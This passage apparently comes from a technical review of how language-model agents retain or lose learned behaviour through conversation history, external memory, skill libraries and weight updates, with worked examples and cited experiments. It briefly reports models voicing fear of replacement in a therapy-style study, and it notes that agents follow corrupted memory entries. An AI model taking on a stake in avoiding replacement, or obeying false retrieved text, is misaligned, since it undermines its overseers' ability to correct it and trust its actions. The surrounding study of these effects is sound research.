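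These figures also show how a retention fraction can be above zero without a leak. If the behaviour is failing to answer correctly, the baseline is zero, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. The model failed 30 times with the full conversation and 5 times with no history, which gives a fraction of 5/30, or 0.17, even though nothing from the conversation remained in the fresh prompt. Since the baseline was already at its best possible value, any later change in wording or settings could only add failures. Settings did affect the results. For example, with the same 46 full conversations, the model got 7 right in an earlier run and 16 after the researchers restored the original order of the fields in its output. Measuring the baseline in the same run, with the same final prompt, would avoid this problem.

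Removing a history also removes whatever was useful in it. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that sent the question to two fresh contexts whenever a model reversed its answer, and accepted the result only if both agreed. Across two models, this reduced the number of persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. In 200 other cases, where the user's correction was right, the rule reduced the number of correct answers from 163 to none because the fresh contexts did not contain the correction.

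### When removing the history makes little difference

If the content of a history is what matters, removing the one decisive record should lower performance almost as much as removing the whole history. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that controlled a simulated household robot. Each model received a long history of earlier activity and then a task that depended on something in it, such as where a book had been moved or which drawer was locked. In the cue-removal condition, the researchers replaced the decisive record with a neutral one of the same type and length and left the rest of the history in place.

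The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four kinds of task and 800 episodes.

| Model | Full history | Decisive record replaced | No history | Decisive fact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.6 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 69.1 |

Replacing one record lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 11.1 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini's by 21.4, most of what the whole history had contributed. Liang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark requires memory of earlier interactions. The averages support this, but the results for tasks where the record showed that a container was locked or otherwise unusable do not. GPT-5.4-mini completed 19.0% of these tasks both with the full history and with none, while Qwen3-VL-8B completed 12.5% with the history and 18.0% without it. Given only the decisive fact, the two models reached 48.0% and 25.0%.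 The information was useful, but the models failed to extract it from the long record. An experimenter who saw only that a model behaved the same after its history was removed might wrongly infer that it had retained the experience.

A similar caution applies to *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026), which addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. The models often gave accounts of their training that dwelt on punishment, shame and the fear of replacement. The researchers measured how densely these themes appeared with and without the conversational history. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), so the experiment found no clear effect but could have missed a modest one.

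The themes still appeared after the reset, and sessions with and without the history looked much alike. The therapy conversation had therefore changed little, and the persistence of the themes gives no reason to think the models learned anything from it. Because the weights were frozen, the themes must have come from the models' earlier training combined with the text still in the prompt.

### When removing the history helps

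Earlier records can also narrow a model's choices. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, asked five language models to choose batches of experiments from large sets of candidate proteins, reactions and materials. After each batch, the prompt showed the results for every candidate tested so far. The models tended to propose candidates close to those already listed. In their written reasoning, they usually said they intended to explore, but this had little relation to how much they actually explored.

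The researchers also gave the models a statistical tool that estimated which candidates were promising and how uncertain each estimate was. In one condition, they removed the list of tested candidates from the prompt. The models then explored uncertain candidates much more, about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method for balancing exploration against known rewards. Their stated intentions also matched their choices more closely.

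The reset was deliberately partial. The tool continued to train on all the results and recommend candidates, so past experience could still influence each decision. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of having the raw records in the prompt. Some of the change may have come from the models relying more on the tool's advice once the records were gone, although Akke and colleagues take the closer match between intention and choice as a sign that the models' own behaviour changed too. It is unclear whether the extra exploration led to better results, since the experiment could not establish a difference in performance across its seven datasets.

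Small agents trained by reinforcement learning provide a clearer example of harm from memory. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) froze the agents' weights after training and ran them for 4,000 steps, eight times the length of a training task. In one environment, an agent had to learn what its controls did and reach a series of goals in a hidden maze. The maze stayed the same throughout, so remembering it should have helped.

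During the last 500 steps, an agent with access to its full history reached 0.8 goals on average. An agent called Memo, which added a new summary about every 32 steps and kept all the old ones, reached 1.8. An agent trained to work from only its recent steps reached 19.2. An agent that carried a short, fixed-size summary and rewrote it every 32 steps did best, reaching 26.6.

These agents were trained differently, so their scores alone cannot show that the stored history caused the decline. The researchers also tested agents that normally kept their memory by wiping it at the start of every attempt at the maze. Wiping prevented Memo's decline, which suggests that the contents of its memory were the cause. The agent with the full history still declined after wiping, so it must have had some other difficulty. One possible cause is that both agents were running for much longer than they had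 in training.

The summary-rewriting agent lost the benefit of its summary when Wang and colleagues cleared it at every rewrite. In a stronger test of where the agent's experience was kept, they inserted a summary from a different task. The agent began to behave as though it were in that task, for instance by heading to the spot where the key had been in another room. The behaviour therefore needs the stored summary, and replacing that summary can redirect the behaviour without changing the weights.

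In a card-counting task, an agent whose summary was cleared did worse than an agent trained without a summary. The first agent had learned to rely on its summary and did not switch to a strategy suited to playing without one. A drop in performance after memory is cleared can therefore overstate the value of the stored experience. The appropriate baseline is the same agent with an empty memory, rather than a different agent that never had a memory.

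### What a deletion can leave behind

The agent's summary is not text, so deleting only a written log of its actions would not remove it. Ordinary language-model systems also create records from other records, and the new records can remain after the originals are deleted.

Even a one-sentence summary can raise a model's score more than the full history it came from, as the robot experiment shows. If a reset removed the long record but left the decisive fact in the prompt, the retention fraction, using the scores with no history as the baseline, would be (58.2 − 10.8) / (23.8 − 10.8), or about 3.6, for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 2.3 for GPT-5.4-mini. However, the researchers wrote those facts themselves, and a model's own summary might be less accurate.

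Shnaidman found that replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored the baseline in 11 of 14 combinations, while deleting the conversation restored it in all 14. The summary stated that no claim by the user counted as verified evidence. The three failures do not necessarily mean that the summary conveyed the wrong answer, because the summary was itself new text that could affect the model's answers.

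One way to find derived records is to track which messages were available when each new one was written. Say that a message depends on an earlier message if the earlier one was in the context at the time, or if it depends on something that was. Consider four messages from a system that plays the button game and then moves on to a game with levers:

1. A program reports that B paid ten times in a row.
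2. With message 1 in its context, the model writes a plan: "Favour the second option."
3. A program sends the rules of the lever game. It would have sent the same rules whatever had happened before.
4. With messages 2 and 3 in its context, but not message 1, the model writes a note: "Start with the second lever."

Deleting message 1 removes the only mention of the rewards but leaves the plan in message 2 and the note in message 4. Deleting message 2 as well still leaves the note, which the model wrote without ever having messages 1 and 3 in the same context. The note depends on message 1 through the plan, so a complete reset must delete messages 1, 2 and 4. The rules in message 3 can stay, and the model can write a new note from them alone.

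This rule errs on the side of removing too much, because a message can be in the context without having any influence. In an ordinary chat, the model has the entire conversation in context for each reply, so all its later replies depend on the first message. The user's later messages usually do too, since the user has read the replies. Deleting one early message from such a chat is therefore a truncation, even if the software erases that message completely. The same problem affects experiments. The conversations that Shnaidman left in place contained both the model's own earlier answers and the user's pressure, so we cannot tell from them how much of the effect came from each.

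Even message 3 can carry information from the removed history if the software reuses earlier computations. To save time, programs that run language models often cache the attention layers' intermediate results for each token. Beyond the first block, these results also depend on the tokens before it. If message 1 was in the context when the model processed the rules of the lever game, the cached results for those rules can contain information about the buttons, even though the rules don't mention them. Removing only the cached results for message 1 would leave that information in place, whereas clearing the whole cache and processing the remaining text again would remove it.

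Other records are stored outside the conversation, like the notes that a product's memory feature saves. An agent that can write files may save a plan in a folder that it opens at the start of its next task. An agent that edits a program or rearranges a room leaves changes that the next agent will find. A statistical tool trained on past results, like the one in the biochemical experiments, still reflects those results after the prompt no longer lists them.

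## How external memory carries behaviour across sessions

Developers often give an agent (a language model that software runs in a loop with tools) an external memory of notes and files that outlast a conversation. This memory lets the agent draw on earlier sessions while its weights stay frozen, but it also makes a complete reset harder.

### From one session to the next

Suppose twenty rounds of the button game are over, and only B ever paid. A typical system carries the experience forward in five steps:

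1. The session ends, and the software keeps the log with some feedback, such as the points scored.
2. The model or a fixed program turns the log into a record. Here the model writes a lesson: "In the button game, press B. It paid every time, and A never did."
3. The software revises the store. It adds the lesson, and may merge it with a similar one or delete a note that it replaces.
4. A week later, a new session opens with the question "Which button do you press, A or B?" The software searches the store for records that resemble the question and finds the lesson.
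5. The software puts the lesson in the prompt, and the frozen model answers with the lesson in its context.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, describe the writing half of this cycle with an update function. In simplified notation, it is:

M′ = Update(M, x, y, f)

The new store M′ depends on the old store M, the task x, the model's answer y and the feedback f. For the reading half, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, give a formula for the behaviour of the whole system:

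π(a | q, M) = Σ_c μ(c | q, M) · π_θ(a | q, c)

Here c is a record in the store, and μ(c | q, M) is the probability that the software retrieves it for task q. The last term is the probability that the frozen model takes action a with that record in its context. Suppose the software retrieves the button lesson 60% of the time and an irrelevant note the other 40%. If the model chooses B 95% of the time with the lesson and 50% with the note, the system chooses B with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

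The software may fail to retrieve a stored lesson when a new task is worded differently. Suppose the same reward program now runs behind a different question: "Into which slot does the token go, A or B?" The lesson is written in terms of buttons and pressing, so the search may rank it below an old note about parking tokens. The model then gets the parking note in its prompt and picks B about half the time. The lesson is still in the store, unchanged, and might well have helped if the software had put it in the prompt.

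### What a record keeps of a tendency

Different kinds of external memory preserve different parts of a model's behavioural tendencies. In Reflexion (2023), a model wrote a critique of each failed attempt and read it before later attempts. ExpeL (2023) extracted general insights from both successes and failures. Other systems store workflows, which are reusable sequences of steps, or skills, which combine instructions with code.

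| Record | Example from the button game | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw episode | The full log of choices and points | Every action and reward | Any conclusion |
| Written lesson | "Press B" | The preferred action | How much evidence supports it |
| Workflow | "Try each button once, then repeat the one that paid" | The order of the steps | Which button paid last time |
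| Skill | A script that carries out the workflow | A procedure that runs the same way each time | The episodes behind it |

With a raw episode, the model has to work out the conclusion again every time. It may also copy the actions and pay little attention to the rewards, as Kwon and colleagues found with programming problems. A written lesson avoids this, but "Press B" reads the same whether it came from one round or a thousand. The lesson would also be wrong if the program began to reward A, while the workflow would still succeed. A script can be the most stable record, but some of the resulting behaviour then comes from the script and would change little if someone replaced the language model.

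### A system that rewrites its own skills

Memento stores raw cases, each with a task, a plan and a mark for success or failure. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces these cases with skills, which are folders containing a written specification, prompts and helper code. The agent starts with five basic skills, including web search, and uses Gemini 3.1 Flash with frozen weights.

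When a task arrives, a small model called a router picks a skill. It is trained in advance to choose skills that are likely to work, rather than ones whose descriptions merely resemble the task. If no skill fits, the system can write a new one. The language model then carries out the skill, and during training an automated judge compares the result with the correct answer.

After a success, the system only updates the skill's success rate. After a failure, it saves a general tip, and a language model reads the record of the attempt to identify the skill most responsible. The system then rewrites that skill's files, or creates a new skill if the old one has failed too often. It runs the changed skill on an automatically generated test and restores the previous version if the test fails. Finally, it retries the original task.

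The researchers compared this system with a version that retrieved skills and collected feedback but never improved the skills. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from eight subject areas, the full system trained on 788 questions and built a library of 235 skills. It then answered 38.7% of 342 new questions correctly, while the simpler version answered 17.9%. On GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as web research, the full system scored 66.0% and the simpler version 52.3%. The GAIA test had only 65 questions, so the gap is about nine answers and could partly be chance.

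The two benchmarks also differed in how often the stored skills were useful. Skills refined on biology questions often helped with new biology questions. In the GAIA test, the system never used most of the skills it had improved in training, because no test question was similar enough. The system kept its skills in both cases, but they helped most when new tasks resembled old ones.

### The argument that a store is only a memo

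Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that gains of this kind are not learning by the model. They call acquired material stored outside the model a "memo". They reserve "internalized memory" for a durable change in the part of the system that processes future inputs, such as the weights, an adapter or another learned policy. They compare a person who has to look up a lesson in a diary with one who has absorbed it. The acquired ability disappears when the software withholds the record, however large the store grows.

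That follows from the frozen weights, but Xu and colleagues also claim that relying on a store can require far more experience, and this claim needs testing. Their theorem concerns tasks that combine known concepts in pairs. For example, a hospital might have its own rule for whether any two of 100 drugs may be given together, which gives N = 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

Suppose the store holds the answers for n pairs, and the agent gets all of these right. For any other pair, it must infer the answer from the examples it retrieves. Let ᾱ be the highest accuracy it can reach on those unseen pairs. Its overall accuracy is then at most [n + (N − n)ᾱ] / N. To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, where δ is the share of errors allowed, the store needs at least this many answers:

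n ≥ N(1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)

If ᾱ is 0.5 and the target is 90%, the store must hold 3,960 of the 4,950 answers. With a fixed ᾱ, this requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of drugs. Training the weights could require far fewer examples. In standard learning theory, the number of examples a suitable learner needs depends on the target accuracy and on d, a measure of how varied the candidate rules are. If the true rule is among the candidates and d is small, the learner can generalise to all the pairs from only a few.

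The gap exists only if ᾱ stays below the target, which is the theorem's bounded in-context-learning condition. Raising ᾱ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the requirement to 2,475 answers, and at 0.9 the lower bound disappears. One correct note stating the hospital's rule could have this effect, because a capable model could apply it to every pair. Xu and colleagues accept this, and their theorem does not apply when the complete system, including its store, already reaches the target.

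The other premise is that training uses an appropriate learner, and fine-tuning a language model may not provide one. In the paper's example, the rule is to multiply two numbers, add a hidden constant c, and take the remainder after dividing by a prime p. If p is 101 and the numbers 7 and 9 give 70, then c must be 7. A learner with the form of the rule built in needs only this one example. But a frozen model given the form could also work out c and save it in a note, especially if it could run code. The example produces a large gap between the two because it gives the trained learner the form of the rule and assumes that the frozen model is poor at this kind of arithmetic.

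The theorem therefore shows that a gap is possible, but not that a given agent has one. Xu and colleagues report no experiment on current frontier models with equal computing budgets, and they say the results of existing comparisons depend on the task. They say it would count against their performance claim in a particular domain if a frozen system consistently matched an updatable one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

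### The model and its store as one system

A defender of external memory can reply that the agent is the model plus its store. *Memento-Skills* makes this case in a fictional dialogue, where a student remarks that the policy changes because the memory changes. Its formalism also treats the current task and the store together as the system's state. In the retrieval formula above, the overall policy π can change whenever M changes, even though π_θ does not. If the agent presses B in a new conversation a week later because it retrieved the lesson, the combined system has kept something from its experience.

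This reply is correct about the product but does not refute the claim about the network. Xu and colleagues agree that a system with a memory store can improve. They also count a retrieval policy as a persistent learning channel if it is trained on the agent's experience. One version of Memento has such a policy, a small network that learns from successes and failures which cases are worth retrieving. Deleting the cases would not undo that training, but the network would have nothing to retrieve.

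To test whether the language model and its memory store together have a disposition, an experimenter would clear the conversation but keep the store. They would clear both to test the model alone. Even the combined system would lack a persistent disposition if its search found the stored lesson only when someone mentioned buttons.

### When a stored record fails to help

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four requirements for retention: preservation, access, utilization and effect. A system can preserve a record but fail to access it, as when an old memory drops too low in the search ranking for the agent to retrieve it, which the paper calls "functional forgetting".

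Missed retrieval is common even in systems designed to avoid it. When *Memento-Skills* tested its router on complete tasks, the router's first choice was an appropriate skill 58% of the time, compared with 53% for a general-purpose text-matching model and 29% for keyword search. Yet the agent with the new router solved 80% of the tasks, so it must have solved at least 22% of all tasks without an appropriate first choice. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent used relevant past experience. Replacing the record, as in the household robot experiment, would be a better test.

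Stored lessons can also become outdated. If the program starts rewarding A, the store may contain both "Press B" and a newer lesson, "Press A". A search based only on similarity could return either lesson or both, and if it returns both, the model has to choose between them. Deleting the older lesson works only if the software can detect that it is outdated, and merging the two may remove the detail that explains when each applies.

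Running averages can also hide a change. *Memento-Skills* scores each skill by the share of its attempts that succeeded. A skill that succeeded 90 times in 100 and then failed 20 times in a row would still score 75% (90/120). The system would try to repair the skill after each failure, but a developer who looked only at the score might not notice that the skill had stopped working. Corrupted entries are a risk for any external memory, because the model may follow false text in a retrieved record just as it would follow a genuine lesson.

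### Lessons drawn from chance

An accurate record of an unlucky event can also produce a bad lesson. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task offered two interchangeable tools and a log of their results over the previous 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

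In one sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, too small a drop to justify switching tools. Nakayashiki chose the numbers so that no single further result could reverse the ranking in any task.

A scripted earlier run used one of the tools and was set in advance to succeed or fail. A model then wrote a lesson about that run, following lightly adapted instructions from ReasoningBank, a 2025 memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A new session of the same model received the full log, the result of the earlier run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first. The memory item was either that lesson, a lesson from a run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Eleven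 models gave 90,084 valid answers.

After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when they had either an irrelevant fact or a lesson from a success. All three groups had the same log and the same report of the failure, so the memory item caused the difference. A lucky success of the worse tool had no comparable effect. The models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant fact.

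ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of this asymmetry. After a failure, the model is told to reflect on why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat, which assumes there was something to correct. In three printed examples where a lesson changed the choice, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run. In a new session, the model applied that lesson to its first choice in the next run, before any error had occurred. Nakayashiki did not measure how often this happened.

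Some of the worse-tool choices were not clearly mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, and the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, which had no such note, the effect was 18.1 points, but there a recent failure could be reasonable evidence that the tool was currently broken. The lesson still gave the model no new observation, but the 11.6% figure overstates the number of plain errors.

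Models also differed widely. When given the lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it. Leaving the worse tool out of their lessons does not explain this, since 67% of the failure lessons that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote mentioned it. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment cannot show whether the difference came from better writing or more careful reading.

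The failure lesson also had little effect unless it was combined with a report of a failure. When the models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The store had therefore not given them a general preference for the worse tool. The experiment also lacked a memory item that repeated the failure as a plain fact without advice, so it is unclear whether the advice mattered or whether a second mention of the failure was enough.

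Nakayashiki added three sentences to the writing instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and worse-tool choices fell to 7.5%. Using the same instruction for successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced such choices to 3.1%. Neither version clearly helped every affected model. All the failures in the experiment were temporary, so it is unknown whether these instructions would also stop an agent from learning that a tool had really broken.

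### Forgetting when nothing has been deleted

An average score can hide these changes in a store. Dong and colleagues tested several memory methods on sequences of tasks. On APIBench, which tests how well a model chooses software functions, one method, G-Memory, raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 64.5% to 80.8% during the sequence. On questions held back until the end, the model scored 67.5% with the final store and 67.8% with no memory.

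They therefore measure what later updates do to earlier tasks. Let M₁ be the store when the first task arrives, M₂ the store when the second arrives, and so on, so that the record of task i first appears in the store after Mᵢ. Let A(i, j) be 1 if the model answers task i correctly with store Mⱼ, and 0 if it does not. After h further updates, backward transfer and forgetting are:

BWT(h) = average over i of [A(i, i + h) − A(i, i)]

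F(h) = average over i of [highest of A(i, i), …, A(i, i + h), minus A(i, i + h)]

Backward transfer compares the later result with the first one. Forgetting compares it with the best result so far.

For example, an agent might face four tasks in a row, keeping every lesson but retrieving only the one most similar to the current task. In task 1, the question is "Press button A or button B?", and B pays. With no lessons yet, the agent presses A, then saves the lesson "On the first machine, the second option pays." In task 2, the same question appears on a second machine, where A pays. The agent retrieves its only lesson, presses B, and saves "Press button A, not button B, on the second machine." Task 3 is unrelated.

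Now test the first two tasks again with the later stores. The new lesson shares more words with the question than the old one does, so the search returns it for both machines:

| | M₁ (empty) | M₂ (one lesson) | M₃ (two lessons) | M₄ (three lessons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, where B pays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 2, where A pays | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At h = 2, only the first two tasks have enough later stores to be included. Backward transfer is [(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] / 2 = 0.5, which looks like an improvement. Forgetting is [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] / 2 = 0.5, because the agent learned the right answer to task 1 and then lost it. The first lesson is still unchanged in the store, but the search no longer returns it.

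In the experiments with Qwen3-8B, backward transfer was often positive after a few updates but did not grow steadily with more. The average gain on a task was often below 5 percentage points and sometimes negative, even one update after the task, when the store had just received the task's record. Forgetting generally increased with further updates.

Some of that increase could come from the measure itself. Forgetting is measured against the best result so far, so a model whose answers vary tends to score higher when researchers test it more often, because it has more chances of a lucky success. If a model has an even chance of answering a task correctly and the store never changes, the expected forgetting score is 0.25 with two independent tests and about 0.47 with five. Running the same series of tests with a fixed store would show how much of the measured forgetting came from the updates.

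## How weight updates keep and lose a tendency

A weight update changes the network itself, unlike a note in an external memory, so it can change the model's behaviour even when the context is empty. How long that change lasts depends on whether the system keeps the new weights and on what training follows.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a developer wants the model in the button game to prefer B without having a log to read. One round of online training looks like this:

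1. The model receives the question alone and answers it several times.
2. The reward program scores each answer.
3. Training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected reward fastest.
4. The software moves the weights a short way in that direction. It may change all of them, or only an adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.
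5. The software clears the prompt, along with any stored notes about the game.
6. The model answers the question again with an empty context.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the standard objective for the third step, known as the policy gradient. For a single answer a to question q, it leads to this update:

θ′ = θ + η · adv(a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | q)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The advantage, adv(a), measures how much better the answer scored than the model's other answers to the same question.

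The update can be calculated by hand for a model with a single parameter z that chooses B with probability π(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and A otherwise. At z = 0, the model chooses B half the time. The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen answer with respect to z is 1 − π(B) for B and −π(B) for A.

Suppose the model answers ten times and gives five Bs, which earn one point each, and five As, which earn nothing. The average reward is 0.5, so each B has an advantage of 0.5 and each A has an advantage of −0.5. Each B contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the update, and each A contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average is 0.25. With a learning rate of 2, z rises from 0 to 0.5, and the new probability is:

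π_θ′(B | q) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

The prompt contains only the question, so the extra 12 percentage points come from the weights. If later batches contain As and Bs in proportion to the model's current probabilities, a second update raises the probability of B to 73%, and six updates raise it to about 90%, the level that the log produced in the earlier example. Relative to that level, the retention fraction is about 0.3 after one update and about 1 after six. Weight updates therefore have no single retention fraction, because it depends on how far the developer trains the model.

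If the developer trained only an adapter, removing it restores the original weights exactly, and with them the old answer probabilities.

Clearing the prompt tests whether the preference for B still depends on the history. Further training on something else would change the same weights, so whether the preference survives that training has to be tested separately.

### Updates that last and updates that disappear

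Some systems change their weights while they read and start again from the old weights for the next text. This is a form of test-time training, in which software trains a model on the input it is currently processing. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, explain the idea with a simplified transformer that has no attention layers, so it can use only the latest token to predict the next one. After each token, the software updates the weights:

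W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

The loss ℓ_t measures the model's error in predicting token t. By the end of a passage, the weights contain information about tokens the model can no longer read directly.

The full system's attention covers only the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. The system updates its weights after every 1,000 or so tokens, changing only MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve knowledge gained in the original training. With 3 billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, the system ran 2.7 times faster than a transformer with full attention and predicted text at least as well.

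Dynamic evaluation, an older method, also trained a model on the text it was reading, but it started from weights W₀ prepared for a model that would not change. Tandon and colleagues instead choose W₀ so that the model predicts well after its test-time updates. This resembles the "slow" and "fast" learning in the 2016 experiments, except that the fast learning now changes weights instead of activations. In Tandon and colleagues' simplified comparison, dynamic evaluation did only slightly better than a model with no memory, while their method came close to full attention.

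This method starts each sequence from the same W₀, so changes made while reading one text do not carry over to the next. If a button log ran to 100,000 tokens, the early rounds would drop out of the attention window but could still affect behaviour through the updated MLPs. Deleting the log alone would therefore be an incomplete reset. Restoring W₀ as well would bring back the original answer probabilities.

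Unlike the reward update above, this kind of training teaches the model to predict the text, so a log full of As could make A more likely even if none of them earned a reward.

Fast weights are a related idea, in which a network rewrites a small matrix as it processes an input. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Memoir*, use this rule:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The vector k is a key, v is the value to store under it, and β is the strength of the write. If k has length 1 and β is 1, multiplying the new matrix by k returns exactly v. Their design combines two sets of temporary weights with two sets that all inputs share:

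| Weights | Shared between inputs? | When they change |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | No | Potentially on every pass through the network |
| Episodic | No | During use, through a smaller learned gate |
| Slow | Yes | During training |
| Frozen | Yes | Never |

A preference for B stored only in the fast or episodic weights would be missing from any session that started with fresh copies of those weights. Jaber and Jaber propose a "sleep" step that would move information into the slow weights before clearing the fast ones, but they did not test it. Their experiments used a model with 81,738 parameters on a short recall task.

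Weight updates therefore make a system's learning last only if the system saves the changed weights and loads them for the next task.

### Why new learning disturbs old learning

Even after a tendency is saved in the weights, further training can remove it. In the one-number model, an update affected only one question. But a language model uses many of the same weights for different questions, so an update on one question can change its answers to others.

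A slightly larger toy model has three weights, and its log-odds of choosing B are the sum of the weights that apply to the question. The first weight applies to both buttons and levers, the second only to buttons, and the third only to levers. The weights start at 0, 0 and −1. With buttons, the log-odds are 0, so the model chooses B half the time. With levers, the log-odds are −1, so it chooses lever A 73% of the time, which is useful if lever A gives the reward.

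Now a developer trains the model on buttons alone, with rewards for choosing B. Each update raises the first two weights equally. By the time the model chooses button B 90% of the time, both have risen to about 1.1. This raises the log-odds for levers from −1 to about 0.1, so the model no longer prefers lever A and chooses it only 48% of the time, even though this training included no levers.

Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The same sharing of weights can also help. If lever B had given the reward, training on buttons would have improved the model's choices with levers.

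### Supervised and on-policy training

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from a fixed dataset, while in on-policy reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for answers it has just produced itself, as in the button update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these as different objectives, the first sampling from the target distribution and the second from the model's current policy.

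Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a simulated robot task with another model. A model can appear to forget less because it has learned less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task while leaving performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks.

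Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with other models and tasks. Their supervised training used correct answers from a larger model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
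|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training sometimes taught the new task better, but it caused greater losses elsewhere in all six rows.

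Both groups attribute the difference mainly to training on the model's own current answers. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning, and in most cases the trade-off between learning and forgetting barely changed. A simpler reinforcement algorithm learned less but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the result. Training on only correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning, as long as the current model produced them. Adding wrong answers to training on a fixed dataset did not give the same protection against forgetting.

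The answers also need to be fairly recent. When Chen and colleagues collected the model's own correct answers only once, before supervised training began, the model still forgot a great deal. When they collected a new set before each pass through the data, the model forgot at most slightly more than it did with reinforcement learning, and this took less computation than sampling new answers at every step.

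Training on a model's own answers may cause less forgetting because it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. For example, a model might choose among three buttons, where B and C earn the same reward and A earns none. Suppose it starts by choosing A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. Its rewarded answers are then 80% B and 20% C, and a model that learned to match them would choose B and C in those proportions. A supervised dataset might instead contain only C, and a model that learned it perfectly would choose C every time. Both policies earn the maximum reward, but the second is much further from the original.

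The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on this distance. For a new policy π and the original π₀, one version is:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for the mixture of B and C and 2.30 for C alone. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the mixture is the closest policy that always earns the reward. They also prove, under simplifying conditions, that policy-gradient training reaches the closest such policy available to the model.

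They also propose that the divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. These figures use KL(π₀‖π), while the proof uses the reverse, KL(π‖π₀), but the two gave similar results in the image experiment. In that experiment, models trained with supervision also forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to minimize the divergence. This supports the view that forgetting depends more on the solution a model reaches than on the algorithm used to train it.

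Chen and colleagues provide weaker evidence, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks. Reinforcement learning had smaller divergences and smaller losses, as predicted, but the relationship was less reliable between two kinds of supervised training. For a small Llama model trained on general knowledge, training on the larger model's answers produced a divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points. Training on the small model's own initial answers produced a smaller divergence, 39.3, but a larger loss, 34.6 points. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so measurement noise may explain part of the disagreement.

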